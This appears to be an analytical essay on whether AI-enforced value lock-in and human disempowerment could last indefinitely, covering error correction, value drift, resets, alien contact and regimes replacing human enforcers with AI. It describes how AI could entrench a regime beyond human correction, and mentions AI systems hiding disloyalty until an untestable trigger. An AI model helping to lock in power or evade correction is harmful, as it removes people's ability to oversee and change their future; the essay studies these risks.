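# Whether AI-enabled value lock-in and human disempowerment would be permanent or merely durable

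## What it would mean for a lock-in to be permanent

In writing on the long-term future, a lock-in is an event after which some important feature of that future is far less open than before. Human extinction is the clearest example. Other possible lock-ins would leave civilisation intact, such as a world government that nobody can remove, a moral code that every powerful actor holds and none will give up, or a transfer of control from people to AI systems. Writers often call such outcomes permanent, but some mean that they would never end and others that they would last for millions of years. The difference matters a good deal for how bad a lock-in would be and how much it is worth giving up to avoid one.

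In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a world government might use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well as a person, to keep a written constitution in force indefinitely. The government builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then makes the AI-run police and army answer to that system. It stores copies of the system's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places. Periodically, it reloads the original system to check whether the working systems still keep to their initial goals after years of learning on the job. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

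Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists four things that could end such a government: an alien civilisation of comparable strength, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources predicted by the second law of thermodynamics, a disruptive physical event on the scale of the universe, or the government's own values, if they come to imply that it should stop. Its leaders might also change their minds, if the design leaves them any power to amend it. The machinery might also decay. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), objects that although computer software is immortal, its values often change and it "consistently rots". Ordinary software is weak evidence, since its owners rarely try to keep it the same for centuries, but nobody has tested software whose owners do try.

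### A regime, its values, and human influence

If the government in the example does fall, whether the lock-in is over depends on what was locked in. That might have been a regime (a ruler, a party, a set of offices), the values of everyone with power, or humanity's loss of influence over its own future. Any of these can end while another continues.

The American founders show how values can outlive the people who held them. None of them kept power for more than a few decades, but the liberal values they wrote into the Constitution have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for over 250 years. MacAskill thinks these values could last far longer, because if the United States reaches superintelligence first and the new order rests on AI-enforced institutions with those ideals, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked. A world dictator, by contrast,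 could stay in office and come to want different things, or could decide to hand power over. MacAskill grants that this keeps the future partly open, though he expects little serious reflection from a ruler who never has to answer an opposing argument. He also holds that the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of an individual or regime. That seems right for the very long run, because the aims of the powerful shape a civilisation more than their titles do.

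Humanity can also lose its influence without any ruler to overthrow. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He cites as a precedent the rise of agriculture, which spread through competitive pressure rather than by anyone's decision. Such a future could keep changing forever, without a stable regime or stable values, and still never return to human control.

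Human values might survive the loss of human influence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention that an AI-based institution could preserve the goal of always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. Such an institution could serve the wishes of a dead generation for a million years while no living person had any say. They also describe a nearly opposite arrangement, in which a dominant institution, with uncontested military and economic superiority, could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system by voting. The voting procedure would be fixed, but most of what people care about would remain open to change.

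### Could not change, or would not

The competing definitions of lock-in differ mainly over whether the word describes what people are able to do or what is likely to happen.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He considers key aspects of the future locked in when they have become "almost impossible to change" (quoted in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman). Work in neighbouring fields also tends to define lock-in strictly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which models how people and AI systems come to trust each other's errors, defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, treats it as a strict form of path dependency (the influence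 of past decisions on later ones). Ordinary path dependency can make one future choice harder than another, while lock-in rules out the alternatives.

Whether change is impossible depends on whose options count. The AI enforcer in the example is physically able to stop enforcing the constitution tomorrow, but its builders made it so that it never would. Changing the constitution is therefore easy if the enforcer is counted among those who have options, and close to impossible if it isn't. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject Ord's test for this reason. MacAskill raises the same objection about human rulers, who may keep shaping a society in a certain way indefinitely. They could change their views and alter the society; "it's just that they won't". He regards these as some of the central cases, and a test based on ability misses them. Ord's own catalogue includes a dystopia that its inhabitants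 want, which fits his test poorly because nobody there is trying to escape.

Institutions can refuse to change for reasons other than conviction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) describes human institutions that lose the capacity for long-range planning as urgent, emotionally intense issues crowd it out and the people who are good at it leave. Below some threshold, rebuilding that capacity would take investment that competes directly with highly optimised AI systems, and rational institutions will not make it. The paper calls this an irreversibility mechanism, but the barrier is one of incentives. Institutions would still be able to make this investment, so the disempowerment lasts only as long as the incentives do. Incentives could sustain it for a few decades, but it is a strong assumption that they would do so for a million years.

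Literal impossibility is also too strict a standard. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves observes that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. Her more serious example is a global dictatorship that will very likely last until humanity dies out but has around a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best futures all remain possible, but Greaves still thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe because it moves so much probability from very good futures to very bad ones. Ord's "almost" leaves room for this case, but the test then becomes how improbable an escape has to be, rather than whether people are able to escape.

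*AGI and Lock-in* therefore defines lock-in as an event that greatly reduces notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, leaving far fewer outcomes with a non-trivial probability. Before a whole civilisation's values are locked in, powerful actors might come to hold any of many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

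This uncertainty belongs to an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and treats only things like the weather as random. Another of Greaves's cases shows why the choice of observer matters. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. But the regime's AI technology has made it permanent, and only the inner core knows this. Although the public is as uncertain as before, the observer is not, so by the observer's standard the lock-in took place at the takeover, before anyone outside the core had evidence of it.

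Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the view of a society that has deliberated for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen to an argument. MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows, but adds that its boundary is unclear because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which he applies to effects that could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and change the expected value of the far future. This covers a society that never settles into one state, such as one that alternates forever between boom and bust within a narrow range.

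The probabilistic approach is more useful for judging permanence because it is based on how likely a state of affairs is to end from any cause, including a ruler's change of heart, revolt, decay or alien contact. Whether anyone is able to alter that state of affairs still matters, because it determines which factors to examine. If nobody can, its lifespan depends on how well the machinery holds up, and if somebody can but is unwilling, it depends on how long their intention stays the same.

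### How long is permanent?

A lock-in is strictly permanent if there is some positive probability that it never ends for as long as civilisation lasts. It is effectively permanent if it could end but will probably last for most of the time that civilisation could exist. It is merely durable if it far outlasts any historical regime but will probably end while much of the future remains. The strict definition is easy to meet, at least if civilisation must eventually run out of resources, because a regime with a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting until then would qualify. Most of the practical disagreement is about the line between effectively permanent and durable.

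Where that line falls depends on how long civilisation could last. A human life is about 80 years, and recorded history goes back about 5,000. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that all complex life on Earth will die out in one to two billion years, and that the Sun will consume the planet in seven to eight billion. They say life in space could plausibly survive for trillions of years. If recorded history took up one day, the Earth's habitable future would last more than 500 years, and a trillion years in space would last more than 500,000.

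A tyranny that held the world for 600 million years would be effectively permanent if civilisation could never leave the Earth, because it would take up most of the time available. If civilisation could otherwise have had a trillion years among the stars, the same tyranny would take up less than 0.1% of the future and would only be durable. *AGI and Lock-in* applies its own label broadly, counting a lock-in of values that later ends, provided that it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. One example is a lock-in that holds for a billion years until aliens arrive.

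A regime can also shorten civilisation's future. An institution very afraid of change might halt all technological progress, and humanity might then never get off the planet before the planet dies. The institution's rule would last until the end of civilisation, but only because it had brought that end forward. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that outcomes which confine humanity to the Earth, usually described as permanent stagnation, should be classed as premature extinction, because the early end accounts for the vast majority of the loss. This is a fair correction, so permanence has to be measured against the time civilisation could have had rather than the time a regime leaves it.

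These spans can be compared using the hazard rate, the chance per year that a state ends, given that it has lasted until then. A state with a constant hazard has at least an even chance of surviving a million years only if that hazard is no more than about 7 in 10 million per year. Ord's estimate of the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters, cited by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is around 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million per year. A regime as exposed to asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics as humanity is today would therefore exceed the limit from natural disasters alone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI civilisation would be much less exposed, since germs cannot infect it and it could use energy sources that do not need sunlight. But its total hazard, including rebellion and software faults, would still have to stay within the limit.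 If time is unlimited, any constant hazard above zero eventually ends the state, so a lock-in would have a real chance of never ending only if its hazard kept falling towards zero.

### Extinction as the yardstick

Writers on existential risk usually compare these outcomes with human extinction, partly because extinction would be so bad and partly because it is final. Greaves explores definitions on which an existential catastrophe is any event at least about as bad as premature extinction. She specifies "premature" because the heat death of the universe will end humanity anyway, and she counts all intelligent, sentient life that originates on Earth as humanity, so evolving into a new species is not in itself a catastrophe. The comparison works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which she notes some ethical views deny. Finality matters because of a common objection, which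 MacAskill sets out to answer, that the effects of anything done today will eventually fade unless it leads to or prevents extinction. To escape that objection, a lock-in has to last about as long as extinction does.

Even human extinction may not permanently end civilisation in this part of the cosmos. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would develop intelligence, culture and technology in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. Failing that, he thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle the region. If both chances were exactly 50%, the region would have a one in four chance of staying empty. This fits his illustration that preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than it first appears if the replacements were as good as humanity. These probabilities are guesses, because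 the Earth has produced a technological civilisation only once and nobody has seen an alien one, but the argument requires only a fair chance that another civilisation would replace ours.

If this is even roughly right, a lock-in could last longer than the emptiness left by human extinction. After an extinction, no humans would be there to prevent a new species from emerging or settlers from arriving from elsewhere. A world government with AI enforcers would suppress any rival that arose on Earth, and if it had spread through space, aliens would face territory that was occupied and perhaps defended.

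## Whether machines could preserve a set of values without error

A world government with AI enforcers might keep newcomers out for a billion years, but its founders' values would last that long only if the enforcers still held them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible. They assume that people will first learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably. An institution bent on lock-in would face an easier version of that problem than most developers do, because human-level systems would be enough. If it were dominant, it could also ban competing AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive. Their values could also differ somewhat from the founders', since a group might prefer a machine that mostly shares its values to a long line of human successors who each pass them on imperfectly.

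### Minds instead of texts

Writing preserves people's words better than their intentions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible, whose authors still influence the world but didn't record enough of their views for us to find out what they would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies raise. Whole-brain emulation, or running a particular person's brain as software, would remove this limit, because an institution could store emulations of its founders and ask them about each new case. If emulation proves too hard, an AI system could answer in the founders' place. It would spend a long time with them, going through edge cases and learning what the institution is for, and would store a large amount of data about them to predict their opinions later.

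Such a system could preserve complicated values as easily as simple ones, because in either case only a large file and a machine to run it on have to last. It might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, or a rule that people make all large decisions democratically.

### Error correction

Computer memory occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest defence is to keep three copies and go with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1%, this is about 0.03%, and with five copies it falls to about 0.001%. Voting reduces errors only if p is less than a half, and increases them if p is more than a half.

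More efficient codes exist for long messages. The noisy-channel theorem, a basic result of information theory, implies that if a message is long enough, encoding it at a fixed multiple of its original length can make the chance of error as small as desired.

Errors also accumulate, so the copies need regular repair. Finnveden estimated how much redundancy it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years, using a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. If the system stores every bit three times and resets each group to its majority value once a day, the petabyte still picks up about a million errors. With five copies of every bit, it has a 99.99% chance of picking up none. Finnveden then adds five backup sites, each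 with a 0.1% chance of loss on any given day and each replaced within a day, and finds a 99.96% chance that at least one is always working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. That would be a heavy burden for all of a civilisation's data, but manageable for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

This calculation depends heavily on the daily repair. A bit that nobody repaired would flip five or six times in a billion years, so its final value would be close to a coin toss, and so would a vote among five such bits. The computer scientist Gács (1986) makes the general point that information stored during a computation decays and "must be actively maintained". Finnveden's scheme therefore needs an institution to provide electricity, spare parts and something to install them for the whole billion years. The file can't outlast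 that institution, because a hard drive left in a vault would eventually lose its magnetism, and no error-correcting code could then recover the data.

An AI judge also runs on circuits, and the ones that do the voting can fail like any others. John von Neumann studied this problem in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. He showed that networks built only from "majority organs", components whose output agrees with most of their inputs, could carry out any logical operation. If a majority organ with three inputs makes a random error with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability a, then its output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³). If ε is 1%, the error rate settles at about 1.03% and stays there however many rounds of voting follow. If ε is above one in six, every signal eventually becomes as likely to be wrong as right.

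*Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists the known error thresholds for reliable computation. Von Neumann's construction, which alternated voting with computation, tolerated an error rate of about 0.7% per component. Later work raised this to one in six for circuits in which each gate feeds only one other. Ordinary hardware is far more reliable than either figure requires.

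The number of repetitions needed to make a computation reliable grows slowly with the computation's length. The institution can break a computation into w steps, perform each step on several machines, and pass the most common answer to the next step. If R repetitions cut the chance that one step fails to about e^(−cR), where c is a constant that depends on the hardware, the chance that any of the w steps fails is at most w·e^(−cR). To keep that chance at a fixed level δ, R only has to grow in proportion to log(w/δ), so the whole computation takes on the order of w log w operations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this result from von Neumann and a 1990 paper by Nicholas Pippenger. Tan and colleagues credit von Neumann with the argument and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof.

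If the overall chance of failure is held at 1%, increasing the number of operations from a trillion to a trillion trillion less than doubles the number of repetitions needed per step. That number rises somewhat faster, but stays modest, in a grid of simple components that communicate only with their neighbours. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) gives a construction for such a grid that repeats each symbol on the order of log²(ST) times, where S is the number of cells and T the number of steps.

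Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of lock-in, accepts the error-correction argument and concludes that a digital ruler could preserve its control "in its exact state without error in perpetuity". This overstates the mathematical result, because with any fixed amount of redundancy, corruption becomes likely over a long enough period. The redundancy therefore has to keep growing, though only slowly. The theorems also apply only to data and computation, and controlling a world involves much more. Formation Research adds that nobody has worked explicitly on these properties of digital rulers since *AGI and Lock-in* introduced them, so although the underlying theorems are solid, the claim about digital rulers has had little scrutiny.

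### When copies fail together

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent. Suppose an institution keeps copies of its founding system at ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction in any year, and promptly replaces any copy it loses. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Even over a trillion years, the risk would be only about one in 100 million.

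If there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that destroys all ten copies at once, that event is 100 trillion times as likely as ten separate losses, so it determines how long the system lasts. The chance of surviving t years is about e^(−t/1,000,000), which falls to one half after roughly 700,000 years. More copies would not help if the same event destroyed them too. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the institution would need to reduce the risk of such an event to about 7 in 10 billion per year.

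Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it is fair to assume that errors in different bits are independent when they come from small hardware faults, but not when they come from larger interference. A meteor that hits a computer affects every bit in it, and no error-correcting code can recover the data. They propose keeping copies far apart. Physical events that corrupt many bits at once are rare, usually local and hard to miss, so the institution can replace the damaged copy from another site. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy every copy.

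Keeping copies at distant sites protects them against fires and earthquakes but not against a flaw in the original software, because every site receives the same flaw. If the founding system misreads a clause of the constitution in a way that matters only in rare circumstances, error correction will preserve the misreading exactly, and a vote among the copies will not catch it because they all share it. A cyberattack could also reach all the sites at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about destructive threats to a dominant institution, since some hacks might do worldwide damage only where power is highly centralised.

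Shared flaws limit how much voting can reduce errors. Suppose that each copy of an AI judge gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and that a tenth of those errors come from a flaw that affects every copy. A panel of three then gets about 0.12% of decisions wrong, and no panel, however large, can get below 0.1%, a tenth of a single judge's error rate.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend panels of judges with slightly different backgrounds, which would make their errors more independent. But if the judges all descend from one original, they inherit its flaws. Judges built to quite different designs would share fewer flaws, but they might start out with different values, and the institution would then have to decide which judges had understood the founders correctly.

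### Values that change without any error

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. An AI system's goals could still change through correct processing, much as a person can change their mind after reading a book without any fault in their memory. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never touched, the institution could mostly solve the problem by protecting that file. But human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly reason as if AI values might be too.

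They list several causes of change in human values: hunger and other biological conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Designers might be able to build AI systems that hunger, ageing and social pressure don't affect. But the systems would still have to learn, because a system that enforces a constitution needs to know what is happening in the world and how to deal with it.

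Learning can also change what the concepts in a goal mean, a problem that AI researchers call an ontological crisis. Suppose the constitution says that each citizen has one vote, and people later learn to copy their minds. Someone who makes a thousand copies of herself might count as one citizen or a thousand. Exact backups of the constitution would not settle the question, because the founders never decided what "citizen" should mean in this case. Either answer could be a faithful reading of the text, and the two lead to very different governments.

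Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose to deal with drift by giving the most power to the systems that have changed least. For routine tasks, the institution can frequently reset its AI systems to a tested state. Work such as scientific research requires too much accumulated knowledge for frequent resets. For such work, the institution could find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it the necessary skill, test the result, and then have copies that spend much less time on the subject approve every new insight or design. These supervisors may not understand the full value of the research, but they could still stop anything catastrophic.

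For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original judge. It would brief each one differently, with the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let the copies discuss how best to brief the others. If their verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, something has gone wrong by the judges' own standards. The institution could also give an earlier version of the system an honest summary of its successor's current goals. If the earlier version is confident that the successor has broken a rule the earlier version treated as absolute, the institution should suspect drift. A majority vote among systems with different histories would remove effectively random changes.

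Formation Research also includes resets among its proposed measures for ending a lock-in, along with random noise in the system's weights and a limited lifespan. A compulsory restart would interrupt the system's control and give others a chance to act. A restart could therefore weaken or strengthen the regime, depending on who orders it. An outsider who shut down every copy at once might free the population, while a regime that reset its systems one at a time, with the rest on guard, would only renew its original values. Formation Research accepts that built-in restarts would fail if the system could modify its own architecture.

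Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaved well until it saw an input its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number or a history too long to simulate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets such clearly unprecedented input, and looking for hidden intentions with interpretability tools, which let an observer read a system's internal computations. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AI could build it, though they are quite uncertain. The testers might also drift after exposure to the same information. In that case, the proposal relies on a few unaffected testers to raise the alarm and have everyone reset.

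These measures would probably catch a great deal of drift over a few centuries. Over a million years, the fresh judge would itself become a problem, because it would start with no knowledge of the world it had to judge. It would have to learn very quickly what the working systems had learned over ages, partly from summaries that those systems wrote. The more the world had changed since the founding, the more the judge would have to learn, and learning is what made the working systems unreliable. Briefing several copies in different ways would expose some distortions, but not one present in all the available records.

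If some argument regularly unsettles its AI systems, the institution can design weak AI systems to recognise that argument and keep it from the others. When a dilemma has no clear answer, it can pick an option that is inferior but not disastrous. It could also ban philosophical investigation, and then even an incoherent set of values might last, because nobody would discover the incoherence. The most reliable remedy, and the most extreme, is to halt technological and social change too, so that the institution's judges never face a situation the founders hadn't considered.

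Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their measures would suppress change of every kind, including changes the founders would have welcomed after reflection. They also acknowledge that frequent resets could be a moral catastrophe if the AI systems were conscious. Another possibility is that all institutions that pursue philosophy seriously would end up acting in much the same way, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. If so, only institutions that refused to investigate could keep whatever values they started with.

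They are confident about preserving information and defending against disruption, and somewhat less certain about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned. They know of no particular credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Over such long periods, even a small risk matters. Suppose some unknown process has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of changing the institution's values. A century of observation would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, yet the process would more likely than not end the lock-in within about 70,000 years.

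Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start with systems that were stable for a few decades and improve them as it found faults. This would reduce the risk from flaws that appear early, but would do less about those that develop slowly. Each improvement would also change the system, and the AI systems advising on the change may already have drifted.

### Hanson's argument from rot

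Robin Hanson doubts that immortality does much to keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. He also doubts that advanced AI would keep its values in a separate module unaffected by the rest of its thinking.

Hanson's essay *Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays. Programmers adapt it to new features, hardware and customers, usually haphazardly. Separate parts come to depend on each other, so each further change is harder and the system becomes rigid. Programmers can "refactor" it, or reorganise its structure to make it easier to change, but the benefit is temporary, and the owners of large systems almost always end up discarding them and starting again. Hanson sees a similar pattern in legal codes. He also cites evidence that older firms grow more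 slowly, and notes that empires have risen and fallen. Biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves because new species and firms replace the ones that decay, but a world government might have nothing to replace it.

If Hanson is right, rot would be a shared cause of failure across all copies. A government whose systems had grown too tangled to repair would have the same problem at every site, so its backups would not protect it.

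Much of this evidence concerns rigidity, however, and a rigid system can hold on to its values. In Hanson's account, decaying software changes less as it ages, until an owner who wants something better replaces it. A dominant institution would have no separate owner to replace it. It could rebuild its police, army and factories from scratch whenever they became unmanageable, and have the stored judges test the replacements against the original purpose. Hanson's example from law shows that content can survive a reorganisation. The emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified in the sixth century, and Napoleon adapted the result almost 1,300 years later. Roman legal ideas outlasted the empire, though with large changes that a strict constitution would not permit.

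The record of firms is also weaker evidence against lock-in than the word "rot" suggests. Hanson reports that firms' death rate does not seem to depend on their age. Old firms may be sluggish, but this finding gives no reason to expect institutions to become more fragile as they age. It doesn't help the case for permanence, because a constant death rate would still end any firm eventually.

Hanson's examples of changing values are most convincing where learning causes the change. Nations and clubs also change because members die or leave and their replacements want something else, and an institution staffed by copies of one AI system would not have that problem. Formation Research describes the effect of such turnover in North Korea, where each new leader brought a different personality and different abilities despite efforts to keep the regime the same. It offers operating systems as evidence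 that digital control could be more consistent, since they behave the same way when the hardware underneath them is replaced. But engineers keep them consistent by constantly revising the software, and Hanson says such revision makes software decay.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman designed their resets and supervisors for AI systems without a separate value module, so Hanson's doubts about such a module do not refute them either. The remaining disagreement is about whether a small, unchanged core can keep control of a large apparatus that keeps changing. Hanson asks whether keeping systems of government very simple and modular would be enough, but does not answer. A stored judge is simple in this sense, but the economy and army that answer to it would not be. Rot therefore seems more likely to make such a regime incompetent than to change its goals. Incompetence could still end the regime,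 particularly if it had become too rigid to handle a new danger.

A regime can avoid most of this by giving up growth, because Hanson's mechanism depends on new features and changing surroundings, and a stagnant society would have few of either. The case for a very long lock-in is therefore strongest for a stagnant civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation.

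### Physical limits

Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes cause global catastrophes mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. Machines with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy could survive until the dust settled. Even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the past 100 million years, did its worldwide damage mostly through the atmosphere. An object large enough to melt the planet's surface would threaten machines too, but such impacts are much rarer, and an advanced civilisation could probably detect and deflect most threatening objects.

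Error correction would also help against a digital equivalent of disease. Biological viruses evolve because cells and viruses occasionally make mistakes when copying genetic material, and selection favours the mistakes that spread. If machines copy their software almost perfectly, selection has far fewer variants to act on. Some variation would remain because AI systems with different histories learn different things, so the institution would have to watch for self-replicating faults as well as changed values. A deliberately designed virus should be grouped with the threats from revolt and outside rivals.

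The ageing Sun sets a firmer limit on how long a regime could last. Machines might outlast complex life on Earth if their hardware could withstand the heat, but a regime would have to move or attempt engineering on an astronomical scale to survive the Sun's later expansion. It could do neither if it had stopped developing technology too early, so the measures that best preserve its values might also keep it from lasting more than a few billion years.

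A regime that only wanted to survive could settle a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages would take a few years to arrive. Judges in different systems could still compare decisions and correct one another. A regime that spread across many galaxies could not rely on this, because signals would take too long to arrive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that each expedition could carry the same well-protected values, along with a procedure for settling differences if two branches met again.

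Even a very low error rate would lead to some drift if there were enough settlements. If a civilisation had a billion isolated settlements, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of drifting from the original values, one would drift every thousand years on average. The original values would almost certainly survive somewhere, but not everywhere. A deviant settlement's ability to end the lock-in would depend on whether it could take territory from its neighbours.

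It is also uncertain whether a locked-in regime could defend itself against attack by aliens. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that any power dominating Earth's civilisation would face competition in roughly a billion years from "grabby aliens", his term for civilisations that expand rapidly through space. He concludes that "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite modelling by Tristan Cook which suggests that first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. Both estimates depend heavily on their assumptions because nobody has observed an alien civilisation, but both imply that contact is unlikely to interrupt a lock-in during its first few million years.

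Contact would end the lock-in only if the newcomers could take or destroy territory the regime already held. If defence is much easier than attack, the regime would keep its territory and lose only the chance to expand. Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against a lock-in of the whole reachable universe than against a lock-in of a single region.

A regime that survived long enough might be safe from outsiders. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space is expected to put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman infer that an institution that controlled its whole cluster of galaxies by then would never meet another civilisation. It would still need usable energy to run its judges and repair its files, and that energy will eventually run out.

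## Whether an AI-enforced regime could keep itself in power

An institution that preserves its founders' judge still needs somebody to carry out the judge's decisions. Past rulers relied on soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom could stop obeying. Political economists have a theory of when such people keep obeying, which helps clarify what AI would change.

### Why anyone obeys

An institution is self-enforcing if everyone whose cooperation it needs does best by cooperating, given what they expect others to do. The political scientist Barry Weingast applies this idea to democracy in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997). Officials respect limits on their power only if it is in their own interest. Citizens can give them that interest by resisting abuses together, but they have to coordinate first, because one person resisting alone achieves very little.

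Constitutional rules often have no effect on the rule of law. *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues that the historical check on rulers has come from the administrators they needed to carry out policy.

A general deciding whether to attempt a coup weighs the value to him of keeping his post (w) against the value of seizing power (G) and the loss he would suffer if the coup failed (L). If he thinks a coup would succeed with probability p, he stays loyal as long as w is at least pG − (1 − p)L. If w is 1, G is 100 and L is 10, he gains by plotting once p exceeds 10%. His estimate of p depends mostly on what he expects the other generals to do, so an army that has been loyal for decades can desert within a week if those expectations change.

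Most democratic constitutions don't last. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) gives a half-life of sixteen years for those adopted between 1789 and 2005.

If nobody gains by defecting, however, it is hard to see why an institution would ever change without an outside shock. Greif and Laitin (2004) argue in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* that institutions slowly alter the conditions that support them. They call these conditions "quasi-parameters", which people treat as fixed in the short run although the institution is constantly changing them. State pensions, for example, help people live longer and give them less reason to have children, so over time there are more pensioners and fewer workers to pay for them. The scheme becomes a worse deal, but political support for it grows because more voters are old. Greif and Laitin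 would call the scheme self-reinforcing, meaning that it could now survive a wider range of circumstances than before.

Some institutions undermine themselves. Medieval Venice and Genoa both had self-enforcing political regimes, but only the Venetian one was self-reinforcing, and Genoa fell into civil war and economic stagnation. People may behave as before for a long time while an institution weakens, because they don't notice the change or can't agree on an alternative, so the eventual break looks sudden. Greif and Laitin conclude that an institution must reinforce itself at least weakly or it will eventually stop being self-enforcing. A permanent regime would have to meet this condition for as long as civilisation lasted.

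### Why total rule has been unstable

The economist Bryan Caplan, in extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its citizens return to relatively normal lives after Mao died.

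Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's main difficulty is succession. It has to keep finding leaders who believe in it, and contact with freer countries tends to demoralise those leaders. If the regime cuts its future leaders off from the outside world, it falls dangerously behind its rivals. In a later post on Econlib (2010), Caplan blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted communists such as Gorbachev, and claims that Stalin in his place would have murdered a few million people and kept power. Nobody can test this claim, and even Stalin would have needed people willing to do the killing.

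Two developments would remove Caplan's dilemma: a technology that solves the problem of succession, and a world government, which would have no freer countries to compete with. He calls the first the great technological danger and the second the great political one. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse, and AI could weaken all three.

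### Replacing the supporters

An AI soldier built to uphold a constitution has no career to protect and nothing to gain from a coup, so it wouldn't weigh the personal risks and rewards as a general would. It would disobey only if its goals were wrong or had changed, or if someone had tampered with it. The same is true of AI tax collectors and judges. A ruler who had enough of them would no longer need the human administrators who constrained earlier rulers. Even if citizens coordinated perfectly, they might find that no soldier would change sides.

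MacAskill, writing for Forethought, imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of Stalin, and MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. Copying Stalin would remove the problem of finding a successor, but the copies may not be loyal. If Stalin wanted above all to be in charge himself, each copy might want the same and plot against the others. The regime would be safer with enforcers whose goal was to uphold a constitution, whoever held office.

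Rulers could also change the people they rule. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and that parents or governments will probably be able to choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictator could then fill the world with citizens who sincerely approve of him. He would not need to spy on people who were certain never to rebel, so his dictatorship needn't be totalitarian.

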